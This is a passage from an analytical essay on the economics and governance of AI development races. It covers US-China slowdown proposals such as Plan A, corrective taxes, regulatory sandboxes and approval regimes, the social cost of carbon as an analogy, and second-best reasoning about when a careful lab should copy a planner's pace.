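A rival's carelessness is a stronger argument against slowing down alone than against a joint slowdown. It is also weaker evidence than it seems that an American victory would be safe. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, when one state minds a disaster less than the other, the more careful state also lowers its safety to keep up.

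Katzke and Futerman accept the premise of military dominance and argue that it makes racing self-defeating. If American superintelligence would destroy China's ability to deter an attack, China has a strong reason to sabotage or bomb American data centers before the project is finished. The United States could avoid that risk in three ways, and none of them is attractive:

- China might not understand what superintelligence can do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
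- The project might stay secret, but huge data centers are hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

The premise also implies that a loss of control is more likely. Superintelligence gives one country a decisive advantage only if capabilities jump too quickly for others to match, and such a jump leaves little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over other Americans, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

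For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Each state therefore does best by matching its rival's choice. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least an 11% chance that its rival will too, so even unreliable inspections could give it enough confidence to hold back.

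That 11% depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it were 11, the state would race even if it trusted its rival completely, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who expects to control superintelligence and keep power from becoming too concentrated at home will assign a high payoff to racing alone, so Katzke and Futerman's argument works only on leaders who share their view of the dangers.

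### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a slowdown meant to work between states that do not trust each other. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explains the plan's four principles. The two countries forbid the very rapid progress that would come from letting AI automate AI research. Developers publish what happens in their research data centers, though customers' use of AI stays private. Companies in several countries are allowed to catch up with the leaders. Both sides make the progress reversible, in case the deal collapses.

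Inspectors would have to check that known data centers are used as their owners claim, and that there are no large hidden ones. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains how this could work. Only a few companies can design or manufacture advanced AI chips, so the two governments could jointly control where new chips go. They would trace existing chips through sales records and data centers' heavy power use, then move them to sites that both sides can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. If China secretly kept the other 1.5%, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them.

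Plan A replaces the missing enforcer with a threat. Each country would build its new data centers where the other could destroy them without starting a war, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Alternatively, each would give the other a switch to disable them. If the agreement broke down, both would lose the chips they had added since signing it, so a cheater would have to race with roughly the computing power it had at the start. The threat is less useful against a state that is already close to superintelligence and no longer needs the new chips.

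The plan puts the chance of something like it happening at only 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a stricter agreement led by the same two countries. It would halt dangerous advances until development could proceed without catastrophic risks. They too make verification central because the parties don't trust each other.

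In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a common danger doesn't settle which country will be more powerful afterward. A deal would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which might lead China to sign and Washington to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. *Introducing Plan A* unintentionally supports this objection by arguing that China would agree partly because it is losing and would benefit from an enforced tie.

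The United States might still be better off accepting a tie. In Stafford and colleagues' model, letting a hostile and capable laggard catch up makes the race safer. The leader could also offer to share some discoveries if the laggard gives up the dangerous technology. But Stafford and Trager (2022) find in *The IAEA Solution* that when the prize is large, this bargain can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two.

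### Lead, verification and shared belief

How long the United States could slow down alone depends on its lead and on how much China learns from American work. Suppose it leads by six months and halves its speed. If China continues at full speed, it catches up in a year. If half of China's progress comes from following American advances, China slows to three quarters of its speed and takes two years to catch up. Kokotajlo thinks that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, and now favors regulating at home first and then inviting China to match it. If he is right, there is less reason to think that slowing down would let China win, though a lead of a few months still wouldn't last through the decade in Plan A.

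Fear of losing that lead already affects American policy. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), President Trump postponed an order on voluntary government reviews of new models in May 2026 because he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way" of leading China. He signed a weaker version on June 2. Ferguson, a historian who favors arms control for AI, saw little sign of an agreement between the two countries.

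The evidence on verification comes mostly from people who want an agreement. *Introducing Plan A* says that the necessary monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. 80,000 Hours estimates that the hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. These estimates are for equipment that nobody has yet tried between rival states. The 98.5% figure will become less reassuring as better chips and algorithms make it possible to train dangerous AI with less hardware.

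Inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see military secrets, and Katzke and Futerman cite research that attributes the rarity of arms control to this problem. They expect an agreement on superintelligence to avoid it because such a project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary civilian AI. That is doubtful when companies sell general-purpose models and also use them to develop the next generation. Plan A would separate research from serving customers to address this, but inspectors would still have to verify the separation.

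Even agreements with working inspections can lapse. *Introducing Plan A* notes that Russia and the United States limited their nuclear arsenals for decades, but the last treaty was suspended in 2023 because of tensions over Ukraine and expired in 2026.

There is more evidence of a shared belief in the danger among experts than among leaders. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua, says that many experts on both sides have similar concerns about where AI is heading. Leaders have agreed on narrower points. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden accepted that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

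In September 2026, however, neither China nor Trump welcomed the American companies' call for slower development. Either government may be more worried than it admits, but unstated worry doesn't help its rival decide whether to trust it. At their meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, which could give each side a better idea of what the other believes. Sun, also at Tsinghua, still expects verification problems and a lack of trust to hinder arms control, and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects.

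## Turning a planner's optimum into a tax, a rule or a price

Economists work out what a planner would choose and what firms choose, then design a tax or a rule that brings the firms' choices in line with the planner's. This relies on a government's power to fine companies. The United States and China both have that power, but no court can fine either country for racing.

The usual instrument is a corrective tax, which charges an actor for the harm it does to others. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. In the take-home exam, Ann and Ben each gain 1 by switching to AI and lower the other's payoff by 4. If the school charged each of them 4 for using AI, both would write their own papers, even though they would be just as selfish as before.

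### Why a planner waits and firms hurry

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this method to AI. Each sector in its model economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. In the paper's numerical example, the new technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, such as pervasive disinformation or mass unemployment. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. From then on, each sector that uses the new technology does damage worth between one and five times its output, and half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

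Each year without a disaster is good news. The probability that one is still coming falls from 20% to 8% after 20 years and to 3% after 40. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that this news arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology, so waiting costs only the extra output. A planner lets a sector switch when the extra output is worth more than the expected loss:

Qₙ − Qₒ > μλη · [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)·Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)].

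Here Qₒ and Qₙ are the sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, gₒ and gₙ are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The probability that a disaster is coming is μ, the rate at which it would arrive is λ, and the chance that the sector would then be stuck is η. The damage is δ times the sector's output. The bracket contains everything a stuck sector loses, which is the old technology's output and the damage in excess of the new technology's output.

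Suppose a sector would do damage worth three times its output, the discount rate is 4%, and the old and new technologies grow by 2% and 2.6% a year. After 30 years, the new technology produces 120 for every 100 the old one produces, so switching would gain 20 a year. Because the expected loss is 29, the planner waits another five years.

A firm makes the same comparison but counts only the damage that it bears itself. In the example, this is the square root of δ, or 1.7 times output instead of three. The firm puts the expected loss at 15 and has already been using the technology for about three years. The formula gives these shares of sectors that use it:

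| Years from now | Planner, 2.6% growth | Firms, 2.6% growth | Planner, 3.8% growth | Firms, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | Under 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |

The planner adopts the technology gradually because the least harmful sectors can safely start first, while the others wait for more good news. The planner soon becomes more cautious about a technology that improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage and the damage keeps growing. At 2.6% growth, a permanent harm has a present value of 71 times its first-year amount, and at 3.8% the multiple rises to 500. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

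The dates deserve little weight. The new technology starts no better than the old one and is still only 11% better after 18 years, so the planner loses very little by waiting. The model also works only if growth is below the 4% discount rate, which rules out the 10% growth that Jones assumed. Damage in the model is lost output, after which the economy continues, so the model does not cover extinction.

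### Why one tax does not suit every sector

The tax that makes a firm choose as the planner would is the expected damage that it leaves out. If γ is the damage that the firm counts, as a multiple of its output, the tax is

τ = μλη · (δ − γ) · Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ).

For the firm in the example, the tax is 14 a year. With it, the expected cost of switching rises from 15 to 29, the planner's figure. The tax has to change over time, because a more capable technology can do more damage, while each year without a disaster makes one less likely. It eventually falls to zero only if λ is larger than gₙ, meaning that people learn about the danger faster than the technology grows.

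The correct tax differs between sectors, and a government may not be able to set a separate one for each. Suppose that after 30 years, AI in social media would do damage equal to four times the sector's output, but the companies would bear only a quarter of it. AI in hospitals would do half as much damage, and the hospitals would bear all of it. The planner would let the hospitals switch to AI and make social media wait. But after subtracting their own expected losses, social media companies gain 13 by switching and hospitals gain only 2, so any single tax high enough to stop the companies would also stop the hospitals.

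Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a single tax can reproduce the planner's choices only if the sectors that would do the most damage would also bear the most damage themselves. A tax can delay adoption, but the firms with the least to lose will still adopt first. Jones's proposed tax on AI chips has the same limitation, because the rate is the same whether a chip is used for hospital software or a propaganda campaign.

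Their alternative is a regulatory sandbox, which lets the less harmful sectors use the technology freely and bans it in the others until a set date. As long as firms everywhere ignore part of the damage, some sandbox is better than no regulation, and a sandbox combined with a tax is better still. The regulator needs to know roughly which uses are dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman consider this realistic, since the European Union's proposal for its AI Act already applied different rules to high-risk uses. A sandbox controls who uses AI, but much of the danger in the race models comes from the labs that develop it.

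### When a developer can't pay or doesn't agree

A corrective tax works only if the developer can pay it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised 2024), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study a single developer who decides how novel to make an algorithm and when to release it. The more novel the algorithm is, the less anyone knows about the harm it might do. The developer suffers from that harm as much as anyone else, but ignores its effect on other people.

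Suppose an AI product is worth $100 to each buyer, and there is a 10% chance that every copy will do $2,000 of damage to other people. The expected damage is $200 per copy, so nobody should release the product. A developer who had to pay for all the damage would keep it off the market. But if limited liability caps the developer's losses at its revenue of $100 per copy, it expects to pay 10% of that, or $10, and releases the product for an expected profit of $90 per copy. In the extreme case of extinction, the developer would pay nothing, because nobody would be left to collect.

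The government could instead charge the expected damage of $200 before release. This works even if the developer has no other money, because the tax would take everything it earned. But developers would usually pay for harm that never happened, and they would resist the tax.

They may also disagree about the probability. If the developer thinks the chance of harm is 2%, it expects damage of only $40 and would release the product even if it had to pay for all the damage afterward. To stop it, the government would have to add a surcharge of up to $160 that depends on what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues' formula for this surcharge is far too low because it covers only one person's share of the disagreement. A developer who knew about the surcharge would also pretend to be pessimistic to reduce it.

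A tax charged in advance, based on the government's own estimate, mostly avoids this problem at release. But it doesn't correct the earlier decision about what to build. An optimistic developer expects the evidence to turn out well and the tax to be low, so it may build something riskier than the government would want.

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that corrective taxes are unworkable for AI and recommend testing and approval, much as governments do for new drugs. The regulator can require a trial with a small group of users before deciding on a general release. If a trial reveals whether the product in the example is harmful, the regulator approves it 90% of the time, and the expected benefit is $90 per buyer. An immediate release would lose $100 per buyer, and a ban would gain nothing. The regulator doesn't have to know what the developer believes or how much it can pay.

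For any given algorithm, this regulator makes the same decisions as a planner, but it can't control how novel the algorithm is. It could threaten to reject everything riskier than the planner's choice, but once a developer has built something that passes the tests, rejecting it would only deprive people of a useful product. Developers know this, so they can choose more novelty than the planner would. But in one example, a planner who can test and withdraw an algorithm prefers a more novel one than an unregulated developer would build.

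Testing also changes the case for waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner learns just by letting time pass. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Gans has argued that faster adoption may be better when people learn about harms only by using AI, especially if society can reverse the adoption.

Approval works well if a small trial reveals the harm and the developer can then withdraw the product. A system that could escape during a trial, or that is dangerous as soon as a lab has trained it, meets neither condition. Regulators also need expertise and computing power of their own. In a 2024 count that Guerreiro and colleagues cite, companies had built 71 of 81 large AI models by themselves, and governments had built two.

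*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) finds that instruments that act after the fact, especially liability, outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios because they let a government wait until it knows how harmful a technology is. This advantage holds for fraud or faulty medical advice, where victims can sue a solvent company, but disappears if the harm is too large for anyone to compensate.

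### What a national regulator can't reach

Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that they describe a single country. Suppose the regulator in the $100 example works for a country with a quarter of the world's people, and the damage falls evenly on everyone. The regulator counts only $50 of the expected $200 in damage and approves the product for immediate release. Four such regulators, each competently protecting its own citizens, would all approve a product that the world should reject.

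A regulator that does want to stop the product can keep it out of its own market, whoever made it. But it can't stop people abroad from using the product, inspect a foreign lab without permission, or make a foreign company pay for damage if that company has no assets in the country.

### A worldwide price used by one government

Climate economists faced this difficulty decades ago, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. They calculate the social cost of carbon, the money value of all future damage from one more ton. As Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Economic Damages from Climate Change to U.S. Populations*, economists project the world's population, income, emissions, temperatures and damages, then repeat the projection with slightly higher emissions. They discount both streams of damage to the present and divide the difference by the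 number of extra tons.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) puts the cost of a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $190, using a discount rate that starts at 2%. The figure is $340 if the rate starts at 1.5%, and $120 if it starts at 2.5%.

The social cost of carbon resembles a planner's calculation because it adds up the damage to everyone on Earth. But an official who uses it doesn't have to control the world's emissions. If a rule for power plants costs $100 for every ton it prevents, the official only has to compare that with the $190 of estimated damage from a ton. Jones's planner decides how much AI the whole world will use, which no agency can do. The social cost of carbon takes everyone else's emissions as given and values the small change that one agency can make.

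American agencies began using such figures regularly after a court ruled in 2008 that the government could not leave them out. Estimates varied, the judges wrote, but "the value of carbon emissions reduction is certainly not zero." Successive administrations have since disagreed about whose damage to count:

| Official US figure | Cost of a ton emitted in 2020 | Whose damage it counts | What happened to it |
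|---|---|---|---|
| Working group of federal agencies | $50, at a 3% discount rate | Everyone's | Withdrawn in 2017, restored in 2021 |
| First Trump administration | $7, at a 3% discount rate | Damage within the United States | Replaced in 2021 |
| EPA, 2023 | $190, at a 2% discount rate | Everyone's | Revoked in 2025 |
| Second Trump administration | None | Domestic effects only, without a dollar value | In force since May 2025 |

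*Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, compares the $50 and $7 estimates. Both came from the same economic models, and with the discount rate held constant, nearly all of the difference comes from leaving out damage to other countries. The first Trump administration also used a 7% discount rate, and Resources for the Future, a research institute, puts the resulting range at $1 to $7. A rule that cost $30 per ton would have passed at $50 and failed at $7, even though the climate evidence had not changed.

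A federal court later rejected the domestic-only approach, according to the Institute for Policy Integrity. In Trump's second term, Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions because the uncertainties were too great. This revoked the $190 social cost of carbon (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). A month later, EPA proposed to repeal limits on power plant emissions and gave no value for the climate damage (Chemnick, 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*). In February 2026, Pillion (2026) reported that EPA had rescinded its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public and argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set standards over global climate change.

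### Why one country might count everyone's damage

The $7 figure understates even what the United States would lose. EPA notes that the models behind it left out many ways in which damage abroad hurts Americans. In 2011, for example, floods in Thailand halted the production of computer parts, and American consumers paid more for electronics. Kopits and colleagues, most of them EPA economists writing in their own names, estimate that a ton emitted in 2030 will cost Americans $31 to $85. Their estimate covers only lost GDP and deaths from heat and cold. EPA's worldwide figure for the same year is $230, so by this rough comparison Americans bear between 13% and 37% of the damage.

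EPA also has a strategic reason to use the worldwide figure, because other countries may follow. If cutting a ton saves Americans $7 and leads other countries to cut six more, Americans gain $49, almost the full worldwide value. Even a government that counted only benefits to Americans could then justify the $50 price. But the benefit depends on how others respond, and in the divided version of Jones's spending model, other blocs spend less when one bloc spends more.

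Regional climate models compare outcomes with and without cooperation. In a 1996 model by William Nordhaus and Zili Yang, which divides the world economy into regions, cooperating regions choose emissions to maximize a joint measure of welfare. Without cooperation, each region considers only its own damage and takes the others' emissions as given. Cooperation leads to much larger emissions cuts, but rich countries could lose the most from it because the cheapest cuts and the benefits are distributed differently across regions.

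A simple calculation shows why the gap is so large. Suppose the world has seven equal regions, each ton does $50 of damage, about $7 of it in each region, and the cost of cutting another ton rises in proportion to the cuts already made. A region acting alone stops cutting when another ton costs about $7, while under the joint plan the regions keep cutting until another ton costs $50. Without cooperation, the regions make a seventh of the joint plan's cuts and get about a quarter of its net benefit.

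### How far the comparison carries to AI

Siegmann (2023), in *Economics and AI Risk*, proposes the social cost of carbon as a model for AI policy. Forecasts of AI's capabilities and dangers could improve decisions as climate forecasts have, though she warns that AI may develop faster than climate change and be harder to quantify and predict.

In principle, an official could price a step in AI research the way economists price a ton of carbon. If a training run raised the chance of human extinction by one in a million, the expected loss would be about 8,000 lives, about 340 of them American. If every life counted equally, a price based only on American lives would be about 4% of the worldwide price. For carbon, the official domestic figure was 14% of the worldwide one, $7 against $50. A government that counted only its own citizens would therefore underprice AI risk by a larger proportion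 than carbon.

Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction, whereas climate economists can check parts of their models against temperatures, harvests and deaths that have already occurred. If the carbon price is too low, the world emits too much for some years, but a later government can raise it. A mistake about an AI that escapes human control might leave no later government to correct it. The carbon method is also weakest where climate change most resembles AI risk, because EPA's estimates omit the damage from passing critical thresholds in nature or society, which could be sudden and irreversible.

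Some governments set a carbon price without valuing the damage from emissions in money. According to GAO, France and the United Kingdom start from an emissions target and estimate the price needed to reach it. A government could likewise set a maximum acceptable risk from AI and look for the cheapest way to stay below it. It would not need a dollar value for human survival, but it would still have to choose the limit and estimate the risk.

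AI research is also harder to observe than emissions. A power company can't easily hide how much coal it burns, and every ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect. A chip can serve customers or train a dangerous model, and outsiders may not know which. If labs slowed down as much as in Gan's common rule, nearly 95% of computing power would serve customers, so a tax on chips would fall mostly on harmless uses. Secrecy also weakens EPA's strategic argument, because countries can only match restraint they can see.

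Finally, a country that burns more coal gets cheaper energy, but it doesn't beat other countries to a prize. A carbon tax therefore only has to cover the damage, while a tax on racing labs also has to cancel the reward for speed. In Gan's main case, holding three labs at the common rule's pace would take a charge of about 2.7% of a lab's expected payoff for each month it arrived early. Only 0.2 points would cover the danger to the other labs, and the remaining 2.5 points would offset the lab's better chance of taking the prize from them.

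A government has good reason to charge for both when all the labs are domestic, because a prize that one lab takes from another adds nothing to the country's wealth. If the rivals are foreign, the country gains when its own lab wins, so its government will be reluctant to tax that gain away.

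## What a planner's optimum can tell a real decision-maker, and where it misleads

Even a government that refuses to tax its own labs may want to know what a planner would do. The answer has several possible uses, most of which do not require anyone to carry out the planner's policy.

### What a race costs and what stopping it is worth

Tan calculates a planner's threshold for deploying AGI to measure the damage that competition does, not to advise an actual planner. In the earlier example, two racing states deploy AGI whether it is worth 3, 5 or 7. Compared with the planner's choice, they lose a combined 2.6 when it is worth 3, 1 when it is worth 5, and nothing when it is worth 7. An observer who saw only their behavior could not tell these cases apart.

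The gap between the race and the planner's optimum can be large even when no available policy would close it. If one of the two states would deploy no matter what, the other could not recover any of the 2.6 by holding back.

Negotiators can also use a joint optimum as a target. Because it gives the largest total payoff, the parties could always divide that payoff so that each is better off than in the race. But they may have no practical way to compensate each other, and in Nordhaus and Yang's climate model rich countries could lose from cooperating.

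The full optimum may also be the wrong thing to ask for. In Gan's main case, the common rule stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69 and lowers the risk from 75% to 5.8%. Suppose the labs agreed only to keep capability research below 3.1% of their computing power. By Gan's formulas, the takeoff would last about 37 months and the risk would be 33%, so the labs would get 61% of the risk reduction for 37% of the extra delay. The looser limit would also be easier to keep, because a lab that arrived a month early would raise its expected payoff by about 1.8%, compared with 2.7% under the common rule.

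A planner's optimum can also help to test whether coordination is worth its cost. One danger that Bostrom raises is that a temporary pause hardens into a permanent ban. On his figures, a ban would leave people alive today with an average of 40 more years instead of 1,400. Combining those lifespans with Gan's race gives the highest chance of a permanent ban at which the common rule would still be worth adopting:

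| Risk of catastrophe in the race | Expected years of life with the race | Expected years with the common rule | Highest acceptable chance of a permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 340 | 1,150 | 73% |
| 25% | 1,010 | 1,220 | 18% |

People who also value future generations would accept a higher chance of a ban, because humanity would survive a ban. But an agreement could cause other harms, such as conflict over suspected cheating, and nobody has good estimates of how likely they are.

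### When even a planner would stop

A planner's decision to stop is more informative than a decision to continue. Jones's planner turns AI off immediately at a hazard rate of 2% a year, whatever the level of risk aversion. If the planner's values and inputs are right, any race that continues at that hazard rate is too fast. This is a judgment about the outcome, so it holds even if nobody can stop the race.

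At a hazard rate of 1%, the planner with log utility runs AI for 40 years. But competing labs might skimp on precautions to save time, and if that raised the hazard rate to 2%, the same planner would stop at once. A lab therefore can't justify racing by citing the 40 years, because the planner chose them at the lower hazard rate and with the ability to stop afterward.

A planner's decision to stop is most convincing when the planner has strong reasons to hurry. Jones's simple model leaves out the possibility that AI could lengthen lives, so someone who expects AI to cure aging can reject its conclusion. Bostrom's planner expects such a cure, but still waits until the risk has fallen to 19% if safety work cuts it by 10% a year. At that rate, labs that launched at a 50% risk would be moving too fast even for one of the most impatient planners in this debate. If safety work cut the risk by only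 1% a year, however, the same planner would launch at once.

### Advice for someone with a little influence

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. One reader objected that a surgeon asks the patient, whereas in this analysis a utilitarian social planner decides whether and when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient makes the final decision, but an analysis of the tradeoffs can still inform it. In the same way, one can study the consequences of different choices about AI without settling who should choose. He expects the real outcome to come from processes that are neither morally optimal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks the main question is how stakeholders might want to nudge that outcome at the margin.

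Bostrom's critics worry about what readers will do with his results. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the passage limiting the analysis to people now alive a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as a mere exercise. He has nightmares about policymakers reading Bostrom's paper. He also feared that it would encourage Amodei, but in September Amodei called for a slower pace.

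Bostrom conceded in the same exchange that people would plausibly quote the paper without its caveats. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes this easier by ending with a slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then being ready to pause before full deployment. In February 2026, Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* presented the paper as a "mathematical case for cautious acceleration". That headline mentions caution but omits the assumption that someone can choose the date. However, a magazine headline is weak evidence that policymakers will make the same mistake.

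Bostrom's reply is sound but limited. Most of his tables give the best delay for the whole world, whereas a stakeholder needs to know whether a small delay would help. A stakeholder can work this out from his basic formula. Suppose safety work cuts the risk by a tenth of its current level each year. If the world is about to launch at a 30% risk, waiting one more year adds about 18 years to the average person's expected life. At a 10% risk, it shortens that expected life by about 16 years.

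This calculation could help an official judge policies that have other purposes. Bostrom mentions chip export restrictions, taxes on data centers and laws that make it harder to lay off workers, all of which would probably slow AI somewhat. The official would need to know only whether the risk at launch is likely to be above or below 19%. But the calculation assumes that the policy delays everyone equally and doesn't affect safety research. A tax that delayed only the most careful lab could do harm even if a later launch would be better for the world.

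A country deciding whether to pause alone needs a different calculation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose between safety and racing. Each has its own threshold of catastrophic risk, above which pausing is its best choice even if the other keeps racing.

A simpler version with made-up payoffs shows where such thresholds come from. Suppose a country considers a rival's victory half as bad as a catastrophe. If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is p, and if they avoid one, the country wins with probability w. If it pauses, the risk is halved but the rival wins. Pausing is better when

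p/2 + (1 − p/2) · ½ < p + (1 − p)(1 − w) · ½.

Two evenly matched countries should each pause alone if the chance of a catastrophic outcome is above 50%. A frontrunner with an 80% chance of winning should pause alone only above 62%, while a laggard with a 20% chance should do so above 29%, because it has less to lose by pausing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses an estimate of 15%, which is below all three thresholds. A country that considers a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe would never pause alone. If victory only moved a prize from one country to the other, a planner for both would stop the race at any risk of catastrophe.

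Some opponents of racing also find this choice hard. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that safety work depends on someone being able to hold back capabilities when tests show they are becoming too dangerous, and that a race weakens this ability. But the paper leaves open whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will.

### Copying the planner when a rival does not

A careful lab that can't control its rivals may be wrong to move at the speed a planner would choose for it. The theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956, shows that once one condition of the optimum fails, meeting the others is generally not the best policy.

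*A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) illustrates the idea with a chocolate cake. A cook who has forgotten to buy chocolate should buy a cake or make something else rather than follow the rest of the recipe. Lancaster's example was an economy with a competitive industry, a monopoly that nobody can change and a second monopoly that the government regulates. In an ideal economy, every price would equal the cost of producing one more unit. But if the regulator set the second monopoly's price at that cost while the first monopoly overcharged, too many customers would switch to the regulated product. Lancaster found that the regulator should generally set a price above that cost.

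The same logic applies to two labs. Let a be the careful lab's speed, b the rival's speed and W(a, b) total welfare. A planner who controls both labs chooses speeds at which a small change in either would not help:

∂W/∂a = 0 and ∂W/∂b = 0.

If the rival instead sets its own speed in response to the careful lab's, so that b = B(a), the best speed for the careful lab satisfies

∂W/∂a + ∂W/∂b · B′(a) = 0.

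The planner's value of a usually fails this condition. The careful lab's speed has a different effect when its rival goes faster than the planner would allow. Changing that speed may also make the rival speed up or slow down, which matters because the rival is already going at the wrong speed.

#### An example in which copying backfires

Suppose a careful lab could launch AGI in three years with a 20% risk of extinction, and each further year of work would halve that risk. A planner who controlled every lab would have it launch after five years, at a 5% risk, because by then another year of waiting would cost about as many lives as it saved. But a careless rival will launch in four years, at a 50% risk, whatever the careful lab does. The total risk of extinction then depends on whether the first successful AGI prevents a second launch:

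| Careful lab launches after | No rival | First successful AGI prevents a second launch | Both labs launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Just under 4 years | 10% | 10% | 55% |
| 5 years, the planner's choice | 5% | 50% | 52.5% |

If the first successful AGI prevents a second launch, a careful lab that copies the planner lets its rival launch first, and the risk is 50% instead of 20%. The lab's best response is to use almost all of its lead and launch just before the rival, at a 10% risk, rather than to launch as early as possible.

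If the careful lab's success doesn't prevent the rival from launching, copying the planner still helps. The rival poses a 50% risk either way, and the careful lab adds less risk of its own by waiting five years instead of three. Gan's race works this way because every lab's research adds to the danger. In that race, one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would.

Copying the planner can also be right when the first launch is decisive, if the rival is likely to wait too. Suppose the careful lab thinks its rival will launch in four years with probability q, and otherwise never. Waiting five years then carries a risk of 5% + 45% · q, which is below 10% only if q is less than 11%. Reliable inspections could therefore make the planner's speed the right choice for a lab that would otherwise have good reason to go faster.

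#### Is the planner's speed a sensible default?

A lab that doesn't know which column of the table describes its situation might still treat the planner's speed as the best guess. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defended this general approach, arguing that when governments can achieve neither the optimum nor the second best, they should usually meet the conditions of the optimum wherever they can. Lipsey (2012) disagrees in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, because the effect of any one policy depends on the context in which a government adopts it.

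The example supports Lipsey. Suppose the careful lab knows that its rival will launch in four years but sees a 50% chance that the first success would prevent a second launch. The average risk is 51% if the lab launches after five years, 40% if it launches after three and 32.5% if it launches just before the rival. This uncertainty is no reason to adopt the planner's speed, because going too slowly could be a much worse mistake than going too fast. If going too fast were the worse mistake, the lab should lean toward caution.

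*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, a *Cato Journal* article, dismisses all of second-best theory as a blackboard exercise that cannot advance the analysis of public issues. Admittedly, a lab cannot decide from the theorem alone whether to go faster or slower than the planner's speed. It also has to know how its rival will respond and whether the first success would prevent another launch.

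#### How a pause can change what it leaves alone

Bostrom names one section of his paper after the theory of the second best and lists 14 ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. Many involve something his planner's calculation holds fixed. Research might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could move it from companies to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to support a later one they needed more.

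How a pause comes about therefore matters as well as how long it lasts. Bostrom thinks a government moratorium could last longer than a pause in which one lab uses up its lead, but also carries more risk of militarization and bureaucracy. He thinks the risk of it becoming permanent is greater if it results from a broad political movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. An international ban with no military exemption would avoid some of these problems, but if it lasted too long, no country could continue the work. For two countries that are level in the race, he suggests suspending large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centers are idle.

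Bostrom's list of 14 problems with a pause leaves out the possible benefits. A pause could give other countries confidence to slow down, and he notes that even a failed call for one might bring more money for safety research. He doesn't estimate how likely any of the problems is, so the list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. But the problems are still a reason for a government not to take an optimal delay of, say, 9.4 years from one of his tables and try to impose it by whatever means it has.

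### Whose optimum?

So far, everyone has agreed on what the planner should maximize. Jones's own formulas show how much depends on that agreement. With growth of 10% a year and a hazard rate of 1%, people want to stop when a year of life has become worth ten years of their consumption. If AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate, poorer people take longer to reach that point:

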